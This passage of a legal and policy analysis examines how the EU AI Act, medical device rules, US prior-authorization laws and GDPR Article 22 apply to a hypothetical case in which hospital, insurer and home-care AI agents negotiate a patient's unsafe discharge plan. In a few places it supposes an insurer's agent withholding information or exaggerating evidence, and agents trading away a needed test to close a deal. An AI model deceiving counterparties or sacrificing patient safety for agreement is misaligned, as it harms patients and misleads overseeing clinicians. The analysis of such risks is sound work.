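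The original provider must then help the new one. Under Article 25, as amended in 2026, this help includes technical documents, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This gives makers of general-purpose agents a reason to include that statement, and a hospital that ignores it will have to meet the provider's duties without much information about the model.

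Article 25 also requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools, services or components. These agreements must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The requirement covers the company whose model runs the hospital's agent, and arguably a company whose platform hosts the talks. It does not seem to cover the insurer, which is a counterparty and supplies nothing for the hospital's system. The Act therefore requires the hospital's side to exchange information about known failures within its own supply chain, but not with the insurer.

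### Could the three agents count as one system?

A rule in the Commission's draft might change this. It treats several AI systems as a single system for classification when they form part of a more complex one and their "joint outputs materially influence an individual decision". The rule also covers agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions, if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. The law firm Freshfields explains that companies cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into parts, though separable parts that do purely procedural or preparatory work can stay outside it.

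Read literally, this describes the home-infusion case quite well, because three agents exchanged offers and jointly produced one patient's treatment plan. If a public hospital's agent is high-risk, the private insurer's agent might be high-risk too, because it is part of the combination.

The three agents together probably do not count as one system. The Commission wrote the rule to stop a provider from dividing one product into harmless-looking pieces. Under the Act, a system's purpose is the use its provider intends, and here three providers built three products for clients with opposing interests. A combined system would also need a provider to test it, document it and take responsibility for it, but nobody developed this combination or put it on the market. The draft covers only classification and does not assign that role to anyone.

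The rule would fit much better if one company ran a platform for settling treatment plans and set the terms for agents to join. That company would have designed the combination of agents for a known purpose and could test it as a whole. No company fills that role when three owners' agents simply exchange messages.

### Must anyone assess the combination?

Several of the Act's provisions do require providers to think about other AI systems. A provider of a high-risk system must:

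- consider foreseeable misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems
- make the system as resilient as possible to errors that arise from such interaction
- describe in its technical documents how the system works with AI systems outside it
- analyse these interactions, where relevant, as part of its monitoring after sale

These duties are useful, and the maker of the hospital's agent could hardly meet them without testing it against demanding agents that represent insurers. But each provider examines only how other systems affect its own. The maker of the insurer's agent could test whether hospitals' agents can trick it into paying too much, and the maker of the home-care agent could test whether it keeps to a budget. All of them could do these tests well without asking whether a plan with three cuts is safe for a patient. The duty to manage risks also covers only those that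 a provider can reasonably reduce through its system's design or by providing technical information.

Authorities could look at the whole plan after an injury. Under Article 82, they can order measures against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. But supervision may be divided. The financial regulator would normally oversee the insurer's system, the medical device authority would oversee anything attached to the pump, and the Commission's AI Office could be responsible for the hospital's agent if the same company had built both the agent and its underlying model. Member states must help national authorities coordinate, but none of those authorities is in charge of the negotiation.

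The Act thus has a gap where the home-infusion patient most needs protection. Legislators could narrow it by requiring deployers whose agents jointly decide a person's care to name one organisation responsible for checking the decision. The hospital would be the natural choice because it already has the patient's records and employs the doctors.

### Fines for the state, not damages for the patient

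Breaching Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and those in the next size category, the limit is the lower of the two. Authorities should consider how much damage the affected people suffered and whether the breach was negligent. This limit does not cover Articles 27 and 86, so the penalty for breaching them depends largely on national law. Each country also decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so a public hospital might pay little or nothing.

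None of this money goes to the patient. The Act lets anyone complain to an authority, but it gives injured people no general right to damages. Consumer organisations can enforce the Act through collective actions under the EU's directive on such actions, which could help if the same agents had produced hundreds of unsafe plans. The directive provides a procedure for combining claims, but each claim for compensation would still need a basis in other law.

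A breach can still strengthen an ordinary negligence claim. Courts often look to safety regulations when they decide what a reasonable organisation would have done. A hospital that gave its physician only one line to read would struggle to show that it acted reasonably if Article 26 required it to support the physician properly. German law offers a more direct route, because section 823(2) of the Civil Code requires anyone who culpably breaches a law meant to protect others to compensate them for the resulting damage. A patient could argue that the duty of human oversight is such a law, but German courts have not settled the point.

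The breach must also have caused the injury. Poor oversight could be a cause of the late detection, because a physician who had seen the whole plan might have kept the patient in hospital. Deleting the logs too early or failing to tell the patient about the agent could not have delayed detection. A judge might still hold missing logs against an owner by inferring that they would have supported the patient's account.

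A breach can help a claimant more when the claim is against a maker, because a product that breaks a mandatory safety rule can be presumed defective under the Product Liability Directive. An agent that gave its overseers no way to interpret a treatment plan might violate Article 14, and the patient would then not have to prove the defect separately. A hospital that had become the agent's provider could face the same presumption if it also counted as the manufacturer.

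Complying with the Act does not prove that owners were careful, though they will present it that way, because the Act leaves deployers' other legal duties in place. A private insurer might argue that nobody could have expected special precautions because its agent was not classified as high-risk. But that classification depends on the general purpose for which a provider sells a system, whereas a court deciding on negligence would ask what the insurer should have done about one patient with a serious infection whose hospital stay it was about to shorten.

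## How do medical device rules treat products that act together?

Some medical products from different companies already exchange data and act on it without anyone approving each step. In automated insulin delivery, for example, the glucose sensor, dosing program and pump can each come from a different maker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides in advance which kinds of products may work together, what their makers must test and how the makers will handle complaints. Some of these rules could be adapted for negotiating agents, but device law would probably not cover the insurer's agent.

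### What makes software a medical device?

In both the EU and the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, medical purposes include diagnosing, monitoring, predicting and treating disease. Like the AI Act, the regulation relies on the intended purpose the maker states, which for a medical device appears in its label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Two identical programs can therefore have a different legal status if their makers sell them for different uses. American law relies on the similar idea of intended use.

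Software can be a medical device even if it never touches a patient. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a program was a device if it checked a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses. A word processor, however, does not become a device just because a doctor writes notes with it.

The hospital's agent is probably a device if its maker sells it for planning treatment, because it proposes how long a patient stays, which tests they have and how often a nurse checks on them. The maker's claim that it is a contracting tool would be hard to believe if the instructions told hospitals to load medical records and the advertising promised safe discharges. If a hospital adapted a general office agent for this job, the hospital might count as the manufacturer. EU law exempts devices that hospitals make for their own use from many requirements if the hospital meets certain conditions,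 including explaining why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

The insurer's agent decides what the insurer will pay for. Its decision shortens a hospital stay, but its purpose is financial, so it is probably not a medical device. US law excludes software for the administrative support of healthcare facilities from its definition of a device, and gives determining eligibility for health benefits as an example. An insurer is not a healthcare facility, but the example suggests that Congress did not regard such decisions as medical. The agent might count as a device in the EU if its maker advertised it as able to predict each patient's risk of relapse.

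The home-care company's agent sets the pump's alarm limits and bargains over nurse visits. Setting the limits affects how a medical device works, so that function is very likely a device itself, and EU law puts it in the same risk class as the pump. Bargaining over visits looks more like scheduling. American law lets the FDA consider how an unregulated function affects a regulated one in the same product. This could matter here because a patient who sees one nurse a day instead of three depends more on the alarms to reveal a problem with the pump. The FDA could reasonably ask whether the agent adjusts the alarms after it has agreed to fewer visits.

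### Three makers and one dose of insulin

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to control their blood sugar, and too much or too little insulin can kill them. In an automated system, a sensor under the skin estimates their blood sugar every few minutes. A program called a controller calculates a dose and signals a pump to deliver it.

The FDA wrote a separate regulation for each part, first for a Dexcom sensor in 2018 and then for a pump and a controller from Tandem Diabetes Care in 2019. All three are in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes, and must meet "special controls", which are requirements written for that type of product. A company with a similar product can use a quicker route to market if the product meets the same controls. In February, the FDA (2026) cleared a Medtronic program under the controller regulation. The program has no screen, so patients change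 its settings through a compatible pump or an app.

The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets mostly numerical requirements for the sensor. The maker must compare the sensor's readings with laboratory measurements in a clinical study and show with 95% confidence that, across the whole range, more than 87% of readings are within 20% of the laboratory value. In the study, the sensor must also never show less than 70 milligrams per decilitre when the true level is above 180, or more than 180 when the true level is below 70. Such a reading could lead a controller to do the opposite of what the patient needed.

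The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires the pump to deliver the right amount, detect blockages, and remain safe when it receives data outside the specified range. If the pump loses contact with the controller, it must keep the treatment safe, for example by returning to a preset rate.

The controller's maker has the most duties because its product connects the other two. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires the maker to specify how well a sensor or pump must perform before the controller may work with it, and to have a strategy for ensuring that connected products meet those specifications. The controller may take readings only from sensors cleared under the sensor regulation and send commands only to pumps cleared under the pump regulation, unless the FDA accepts an alternative.

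| Requirement | Sensor | Controller | Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate | Accuracy against laboratory tests, and no gaps long enough to disable connected devices | Clinical performance, safe use by patients and safe treatment when a connection fails | Accuracy of delivery, detection of blockages and safe treatment when a connection fails |
| Disclose | Accuracy, gaps in data, and missed and false alerts | Compatible drugs, and the devices and configurations it works with | Compatible drugs and accuracy of delivery |
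| Log | No specific rule | Orders, confirmations, malfunctions, alarms and connections | The same events, plus all drug delivered |
| Arrange with partners | Secure and timely transmission of readings | How to share and check the interface, and who handles complaints, incident reports and investigations | How to share and check the interface |

The requirement in the last row goes further than anything the EU AI Act requires of the three owners in the home-infusion case. The controller's maker needs a detailed plan for how it and the makers of the connected devices will divide complaints, incident reports and investigations. A patient whose blood sugar crashes may not know which product failed and could call any of the three companies. The plan is meant to ensure that the complaint reaches the company that can investigate it.

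The logs help investigators find the source of an error. Suppose a patient receives five units of insulin instead of two. If the controller ordered two, the pump probably caused the error. If the controller ordered five, either its calculation or the sensor's reading was probably wrong. The FDA lists being unable to find the source of a dosing error as a separate risk to patients, with data logging as the remedy. Version C of the home-infusion case has the same problem, since nobody can tell which agent changed three nurse checks to one.

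However, glucose readings are not on the list of events that the controller must store, so a log could meet the minimum without showing why the controller ordered five units. A maker can record more, but anyone adapting these rules for agents should require the log to include what each agent received.

These rules reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. When the FDA authorized the first controller, it warned that wrong doses and lost connections could still harm patients, MobiHealthNews reported. The rules also do not determine who compensates an injured patient. The plan for handling complaints sets out who investigates, but a court would still have to apply ordinary negligence and product liability law to the findings.

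### The FDA's guidance on interoperable devices

The FDA's *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017) gives broader, non-binding advice to makers of other connected devices. Reed Smith (2017) explains that products are interoperable if they can exchange information and use what they receive. Three negotiating agents easily meet that definition.

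The FDA guidance asks makers to consider what a connection is for, who will use it, what could go wrong and which technical standards apply, according to Today's Medical Developments' *FDA final guidance for interoperable medical devices*. It also asks them to test the connection and explain it in the product's labelling. The maker of the hospital's agent could follow this advice by publishing the kinds of offer the agent accepts and the counterparts it has been tested against.

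The guidance focuses on the risks of the electronic interface (JD Supra, 2017), so it is useful for copying errors such as the one in Version C. It is less useful for the original home-infusion case, in which every offer arrived intact but the agreed terms were dangerous.

### EU rules on devices used in combination

The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes from I (lowest risk) to III. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a decision could seriously harm someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A badly planned discharge can kill a patient with a bloodstream infection, so the hospital's agent could well be in class III. An independent body must assess software in class IIa or above before it goes on sale. Because of this requirement,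 the hospital's agent will usually also be a high-risk system under the AI Act if it is a medical device.

Under Annex I of the Regulation, if a maker intends its device for use with other devices or equipment, the whole combination must be safe, including the connections. The AI Act has no such requirement. Another provision says that a device intended to operate with other devices or products must do so reliably and safely. Because it includes "products", this provision could apply even though the insurer's agent is probably not a device.

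These provisions give the patient a good argument against the maker of the hospital's agent. The maker sold the agent to bargain with insurers and home-care companies, so it intended the combination and should have made sure that the result was safe. The maker could answer that the provisions concern technical compatibility, such as whether a tube fits a pump or a program reads a file correctly, which is how people usually apply them. But this combination produces treatment plans, and it would be strange to call it safe if those plans were regularly dangerous.

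Article 22 applies to a company that combines devices that already carry the CE mark, the sign that they meet EU requirements, and sells them as a system. The company must declare that it checked whether the products are compatible, followed the makers' instructions and passed on the relevant information to users. The products don't have to be packaged together, since the Regulation defines a system as products meant to be connected or combined for a specific medical purpose.

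If the set includes a device without a CE mark, or combines devices in a way that does not fit their original purposes, the law treats the whole set as a new device, and the company that assembled it takes on the manufacturer's duties. This is close to what the home-infusion patient needs, because one company would be responsible for the combination.

Article 22 does not help the patient here, because nobody assembled the three agents and sold them as a set. It might cover a company that marketed a platform for settling treatment plans, with approved agents for each side, but it would not cover a hospital that merely let its agent exchange messages with an insurer's agent.

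### The proposed revision and the AI Act

The EU may soon loosen some of these rules. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), published in December, would amend both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, but the Parliament and the Council have to agree on it. In March, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed further steps in the Parliament. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, written after the May agreement to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules, also describes the regulation as a proposal.

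One change would put some software in lower risk classes. A Commission official, quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, said the aim was to match the classes more closely to clinical risk and avoid strict treatment of software that has little effect on patients. In *European Commission proposes simplifying the rules*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects independent bodies to be less involved in some cases. But Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity* says it is unclear how much software would move to class I. Given the stated aim, an agent that plans treatment for serious infections should not move to a lower class.

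The other change could matter more to the hospital. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* explains that the proposal would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I. This would exempt AI devices from most of the Act's requirements, so makers would mainly follow the Medical Device Regulation instead of two sets of rules for one product.

That is a reasonable aim for makers, but the Medical Device Regulation places much lighter duties on the organisations that use devices. If the hospital's agent is high-risk only because it is a medical device, the hospital could be freed from its AI Act duties to assign competent overseers and keep logs. The patient would then have less evidence and one fewer rule to cite in a negligence claim. Lawmakers could avoid this by keeping the deployers' duties when they move the makers' duties elsewhere.

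### Can a physician review the basis of a negotiated plan?

In the United States, some software that advises health professionals is not a device at all. Congress created this exception in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. The guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is not binding. Software has to meet all four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical instruments.
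- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
- It allows the professional to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

Software for a medical purpose that fails one of the conditions is still legal, but the device rules apply to it. The home-care company's agent would fail when it sets alarm limits, because it is then adjusting a pump rather than advising a professional. It is less clear whether the hospital's agent would fail.

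In one FDA example close to the home-infusion case, a program recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA normally expects software to offer options, but it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. The hospital's agent also presented a single plan, but ten days in hospital was clinically appropriate too. The agent left that plan out because the other agents would not agree to it. It would have a better chance of meeting the third condition if it showed the physician both plans.

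The second condition is also hard for a negotiating agent to meet. The FDA defines medical information as information that professionals generally discuss when making a clinical decision, and accepted sources must support its relevance to the patient's care. Test results and treatment guidelines qualify. A doctor might well discuss an insurer's refusal to pay, but no clinical study supports discharging a patient for that reason.

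For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers explain in plain language what information the software uses, how it works and how they tested it. The output should also point out missing or unusual information about the individual patient. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the condition because it doesn't adequately disclose what it took from the patient's record or which factors most influenced its suggestions. Another program ranks treatments for depression and fails partly because it doesn't identify the studies that best match the patient.

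The one-line summary in the home-infusion case fails this standard. A better display would show the opening request beside the agreed plan, with the reason and evidence for each cut. The hospital's agent could explain why it gave up the blood test, but for the other two cuts it could only repeat what the other agents had sent it.

Whether a negotiated plan can ever pass therefore depends on what "basis" means. If it includes the reasons the plan has these terms and not others, the physician can't review it, because some of those reasons are in the insurer's private instructions. If it means the clinical case for the plan, the physician can review it using the patient's records and the guidelines, whatever the insurer's motives. The second reading fits the law better, since its purpose is to let professionals rely on their own judgment.

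Even then, the agent may have no clinical basis to show. If it traded away the blood test to get a deal, an accurate display would show that no medical reason supported the cut, and many physicians who saw that would put the test back.

The physician also needs time to review a recommendation independently. The FDA does not accept that a professional can do this for urgent decisions, partly because people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not explained which decisions count as time-critical. A physician planning a discharge usually has several hours to think. But if the insurer's agent made an offer that expired in five minutes, the physician would have to rush even though the patient's condition didn't require it.

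### What researchers have found in healthcare

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, reviewed 21 articles and identified seven recurring problems. Several concern the clinicians who have to supervise groups of agents:

- Each agent may be partly understandable by itself, but clinicians struggle to reconstruct how the group reached its answer.
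- Later agents may treat an earlier agent's mistake as an established fact and build on it.
- Agreement among several agents looks like a consensus of experts, which makes it harder for a clinician to disagree.
- Clinicians may end up rubber-stamping decisions that they are supposed to check.
- Agents that summarize a case for others can leave out the unusual detail that matters most.

The other problems include threats to privacy and to patients' informed consent. One study in the review found that people working with confident AI agents tended to credit the system for successes and blame themselves for failures. The physician in the home-infusion case might likewise feel at fault, although the hospital chose the agent that wrote the one-line summary.

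Apparent consensus is especially misleading in a negotiation. If three doctors independently recommend six days in hospital, that is some evidence that six days is enough. But three bargaining agents may accept six days only because the insurer refused to pay for more. A display showing "all agents agree" would then make the plan look safer than the evidence justifies.

This literature is limited evidence about the home-infusion case. Eight of the 21 articles are themselves reviews, and Xie and colleagues did not survey clinicians or measure how often patients are harmed. Most of the systems they describe are teams working on a common task. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 223 studies and found that research was still mostly confined to benchmarks and controlled tests. Regulators therefore have little direct evidence about agents that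 negotiate over real patients' care.

### Which duties carry over from insulin pumps?

The insulin rules work partly because the makers know what their products will connect to. A controller's maker can obtain a pump, test it and name it in the controller's instructions. The maker of the hospital's agent could do the same with the largest insurers' agents, but an insurer might change its agent's model or instructions without telling anyone. The hospital's agent would then be negotiating with an untested version under the same name.

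The parts of an insulin system are also all designed to keep one patient's glucose within a safe range. A faulty sensor may send the controller wrong readings, but only by accident. An insurer's agent might withhold information or exaggerate the evidence for a short stay because doing so saves its owner money. Testing for accidental errors won't show how the hospital's agent responds to another agent that is trying to gain an advantage over it.

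A glucose reading can also be checked against a laboratory test, whereas an offer of six days in hospital has no true value to compare it with. The insulin rules require the controller to remain safe when it receives data outside the specified range, but six days, one nurse check and no second blood test are all ordinary values, so a range check on each term would have let the whole plan through.

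| Duty in the insulin rules | Does it carry over? | Version for negotiating agents |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the identity of connected products | Yes | Check which owner each agent represents |
| Log important events | Yes | Keep every offer, acceptance and change to the plan |
| Stay safe when a connection fails | Yes | Keep the current care in place until a clinician decides |
| Divide complaints and investigations | Yes, with an agreement or platform rules | Name an organisation to receive reports and inform the others |
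| Name compatible products | Partly | List tested counterparts and test again when they change |
| Set minimum performance for partners | Only for some features | Require accurate copying and complete records, but not generous offers |
| Reject values outside a safe range | Not sufficient by itself | Also check the combined effect of all the terms |

The duty to stay safe when a connection fails is perhaps the most useful one to copy. A pump that loses contact with its controller can return to a preset rate. If the agents in the home-infusion case could not agree, the safe equivalent would be to keep the patient in hospital with all three safeguards until a clinician decided what to do. The owners would need to agree beforehand who would pay for the extra days, because otherwise the hospital's agent would have an incentive to accept a bad plan to end the talks.

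Dividing responsibility for complaints and investigations would be nearly as valuable, and the owners would not need to share a goal. The hospital could receive every report of a relapse and pass it to the insurer and the home-care company within a fixed time. If all three kept compatible logs, they could check whether the same combination of cuts had harmed other patients. An insurer that bargains hard over the length of a stay can still cooperate in an investigation, although it may want legal protection for what it discloses.

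Checking the combined effect is the only duty that cannot be copied directly from the insulin rules. In an insulin system, the controller connects the readings to the dose, and its maker tests the result in patients. No agent has that role in the home-infusion case, but the hospital's agent is the best candidate. Its maker could test it against simulated insurers, including dishonest ones, and have doctors judge whether the resulting plans were safe.

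It is less clear who would impose these duties. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, observe that regulators designed device approval for products with a defined use and limited functions, so it poorly suits AI systems that keep changing. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, found that no single American agency oversees a hospital's AI from approval through everyday use. For example, the FDA reviews devices, while a separate agency sets payment policy for Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes.

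The FDA had authorized more than 1,451 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh and colleagues, but its authority depends on a product being a device. The agency could require the maker of the hospital's agent to test how it responds to hard bargaining by insurers, and it could inspect the software that sets the pump's alarms. It probably could not require the insurer's agent to keep a log or reveal why it refused the four days.

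## When must a human approve the outcome, and does approval work?

The hospital's physician approved the home-infusion plan after reading a one-line summary, and the patient still came to harm. Many laws on automated decisions rely on human approval as their main safeguard. American rules require a clinician to review some of an insurer's decisions, and EU data protection law restricts important decisions made without human involvement. Neither would necessarily have ensured that the complete plan reached someone with the time to review it and the power to refuse it.

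### AI on both sides of prior authorization

American hospitals and doctors use AI to gather records, fill in prior authorization requests and draft appeals, and insurers use it to assess what they receive. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey in which 84% of 93 insurers in 16 states used AI or machine learning. That figure covers many uses, including chronic disease management programmes.

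The figures for prior authorization alone are lower. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the same 2024 survey, 37% of insurers used AI for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims, and 56% for utilization management, the broader work of checking whether care is necessary. Healthcare Brew's *The AI arms race between insurers, providers has begun* gives 68% for approving prior authorization requests, apparently because it also counts insurers that were only exploring this use. It gives 12% for using or considering AI to deny requests, although the nine insurers it mentions would be just under 10% of 93.

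None of these figures measures how often an insurer's agent bargains with a hospital's. Much of the process is still manual. Healthcare Economist's *How are payers and providers using AI?*, summarizing a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, reports that only 40% of prior authorization transactions are automated. Federal rules require many health plans to offer an electronic connection for these requests by 1 January 2027, but Heath (2026), in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*, found in November that few insurers were prepared.

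One participant in the Peterson institute's workshop complained that a review queue was growing because "bots don't get tired of asking questions". Fawad Butt, a former data chief at UnitedHealthcare, told Healthcare Brew to expect "agent wars galore", though his start-up sells agents to both sides. The government is testing AI for prior authorization in traditional Medicare. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes errors and delays that doctors and patients reported in that trial.

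### Which insurance decisions need a clinician?

Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans as an alternative to traditional Medicare. The federal rule requires a clinician with suitable expertise to review any "partially or fully adverse" decision on medical necessity before the plan issues it (January 2025 text, published by FindLaw). A decision is partially adverse if, for example, the insurer finds only six of ten requested hospital days medically necessary.

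Federal guidance from 2024 lets Medicare Advantage plans use AI to assist with decisions. But a plan cannot rely on an algorithm that uses a larger data set instead of the individual patient's history, doctor's recommendations or notes, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The plan must also make sure its software follows the rules, according to HRS (2024). In April 2025 the Trump administration declined to adopt further proposals on AI, according to Patil and Graham's *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*. The administration confirmed that patients can appeal denials made before, during or after treatment. Plans must also notify both the patient and the provider of their decisions, according to SGO's *MA Part D Plan Year 2026 final rule summary* (2025).

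States have gone further. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI this year, after at least six others had done so. California's earlier law, SB 1120, is one of the strictest. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field may decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. The insurer must give the provider that clinician's name and direct phone number.

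Iowa's law is more permissive about AI but more specific about the reviewer. Under the Iowa General Assembly's *House File 2635*, AI can carry out the first review but cannot be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request. For requests from January 2027, a clinician must make any decision to deny or downgrade and sign the written reasons. The clinician must work in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting provider and be an employee or contractor of the insurer or its review company.

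| Rule | Does a partial cut count? | What must the clinician do? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | Yes | Review the decision before the plan issues it |
| California | Yes, as a modification | Make the decision |
| Iowa | Yes, if it moves the patient to lower-level care | Make the decision and sign the reasons |
| Washington | Yes for the limit on AI, no for disclosing the reviewer's credentials | Make any denial |
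| Georgia, from January 2027 | Only if it is an "adverse determination" | Take part in the review |

The Washington entry combines RISE's account with National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), which notes that the duty to disclose credentials does not cover downgrades. The Georgia entry is based on the Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444*. Some insurers already treat a partial cut as a formal outcome. HPSJ's *PH05 Prior Authorizations* (2026), a health plan's policy, has an "Approve with Modification" category for requests that are only partly necessary or ask for too much. Only pharmacists and physicians can use it.

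The state laws generally do not apply to Medicare Advantage. KFF explains that federal law also exempts employers' self-funded plans from most state insurance rules, and most workers with insurance through their job are in such plans. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override many state AI laws, which might remove some of these protections. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reported in July that many insurers had promised in 2025 to have medical professionals review clinical denials, but that the promise was voluntary and some did not sign its update.

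### When nothing is formally denied

All these rules start from a request that an insurer refuses or reduces. Negotiating agents can reach the same result without a refusal:

1. The hospital's agent asks for ten days.
2. The insurer's agent replies that it would accept six.
3. The hospital's agent changes its request to six.
4. The insurer's agent approves the request in full.

The insurer's records now show an approval. No clinician at the insurer has looked at the case, and the patient receives no denial notice or invitation to appeal. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of denials made with the aid of AI, but this case would not count toward that figure.

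A California regulator could argue that the insurer's agent modified the request at step 2. The insurer would reply that the first message was an opening offer and the hospital's real request was for six days. Who is right might depend on how the negotiation platform labels its messages, which would be a poor basis for deciding whether a doctor must review a patient's care. Hospital staff, too, can ask for less when they expect an insurer to refuse, but agents can do it in seconds and in every case.

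The Medicare Advantage rule is also weak because it covers a refusal to pay for services that the patient "believes" the plan should provide. A patient who never learned that the hospital first asked for ten days has little reason to believe the plan should provide more.

Even on the broadest reading, the insurance rules cover only the insurer's cut in the home-infusion case, because the other two cuts are not an insurer's decisions about medical necessity. Other laws may apply to the hospital, because Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight find that states are also limiting when AI can make clinical decisions for healthcare providers. But one clinician could properly check the test under one law, and another could properly check the hospital days under a different law, without either of them seeing the nurse checks.

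Two provisions come closer to what the patient needed. In California, an insurer that reviews care already under way cannot stop it until the treating provider has agreed to a care plan that suits the patient's medical needs. The home-infusion patient was already in hospital, so the rule could apply if the insurer's offer counted as a decision. The Georgia General Assembly's *H. B. 197* requires an insurer's reviewer to try to discuss the patient's care with the treating provider before refusing it. Both rules bring the two sides' clinicians into contact, but neither mentions a third organisation such as the home-care company.

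Legislators could close much of the gap by defining the request as the last version a treating clinician signed. Any reduction the agents then agreed to would count as a modification, whichever agent proposed it. This would send many more cases to reviewers, so legislators might limit the rule to serious conditions or to plans that lose more than one safeguard.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

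Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people, including patients, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the organisation normally needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

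All three agents in the home-infusion case probably used health data. If any of them made a significant decision alone, its owner would need one of those two justifications. The owners would reply that no agent decided alone, because a physician approved the plan.

The EU's Court of Justice weakened that reply in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated it. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that it just supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

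The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe no explanation, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The hospital in the home-infusion case likewise has difficulty explaining the insurer's refusal of four days.

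### Is an agent's offer a decision?

The insurer's refusal to pay may fall under Article 22 even without the SCHUFA ruling. It significantly affects the patient, and nobody at the insurer reviewed it. The ruling matters because the insurer would point to the hospital's physician as the human in the process. Under the Court's reasoning, one organisation's automated decision still counts as automated when a person at a second organisation is involved, if the second organisation draws strongly on that decision.

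The hospital's discharge records could settle whether it draws strongly on the insurer's offers. If 95 out of 100 patients go home on the day payment ends, the offer works much like SCHUFA's score, but it does not if physicians often keep patients longer at the hospital's expense.

The comparison is imperfect. A credit score is a prediction about a person, which the Court treated as a form of profiling, while an offer may be only a bargaining move that the agent would later drop. A court should therefore probably look at the final offer, the one the other agents accepted. The hospital's agent might also have resisted, whereas a bank has no reason to argue with SCHUFA about a borrower's score. But the resemblance is close if the insurer's agent predicted this patient's risk of relapse and based its limit on that prediction.

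The same reasoning could apply to the home-care company's offer of one nurse check a day, if the hospital normally accepts whatever that company proposes. The patient could then have insisted, where Article 22 gives this right, that a person at each company reconsider its offer. Three people might each have reconsidered one cut, but Article 22 does not require any of them to consider all three. Under the SCHUFA ruling, an earlier step in the process can count as a decision, but the ruling does not provide for combining several decisions into one.

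Unlike the AI Act, the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage that a breach causes, under Article 82. But the patient would have to show that proper human involvement would have prevented the injury, which is difficult if a person at the insurer would also have approved only six days.

### What makes involvement meaningful?

European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR that human oversight must be meaningful, not just a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A one-line summary leaves out most of that data, so the hospital would have trouble relying on its physician's approval.

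The United Kingdom has a similar test in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act generally makes automated decisions easier to justify than they are in the EU, but it keeps strict limits on those that use health data.

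The British wording is clearer that a signature alone is not enough, but it still does not define "meaningful". A hospital could argue that a qualified doctor's approval is always meaningful. A patient could reply, more convincingly, that a doctor who has not seen the terms is not involved in choosing them.

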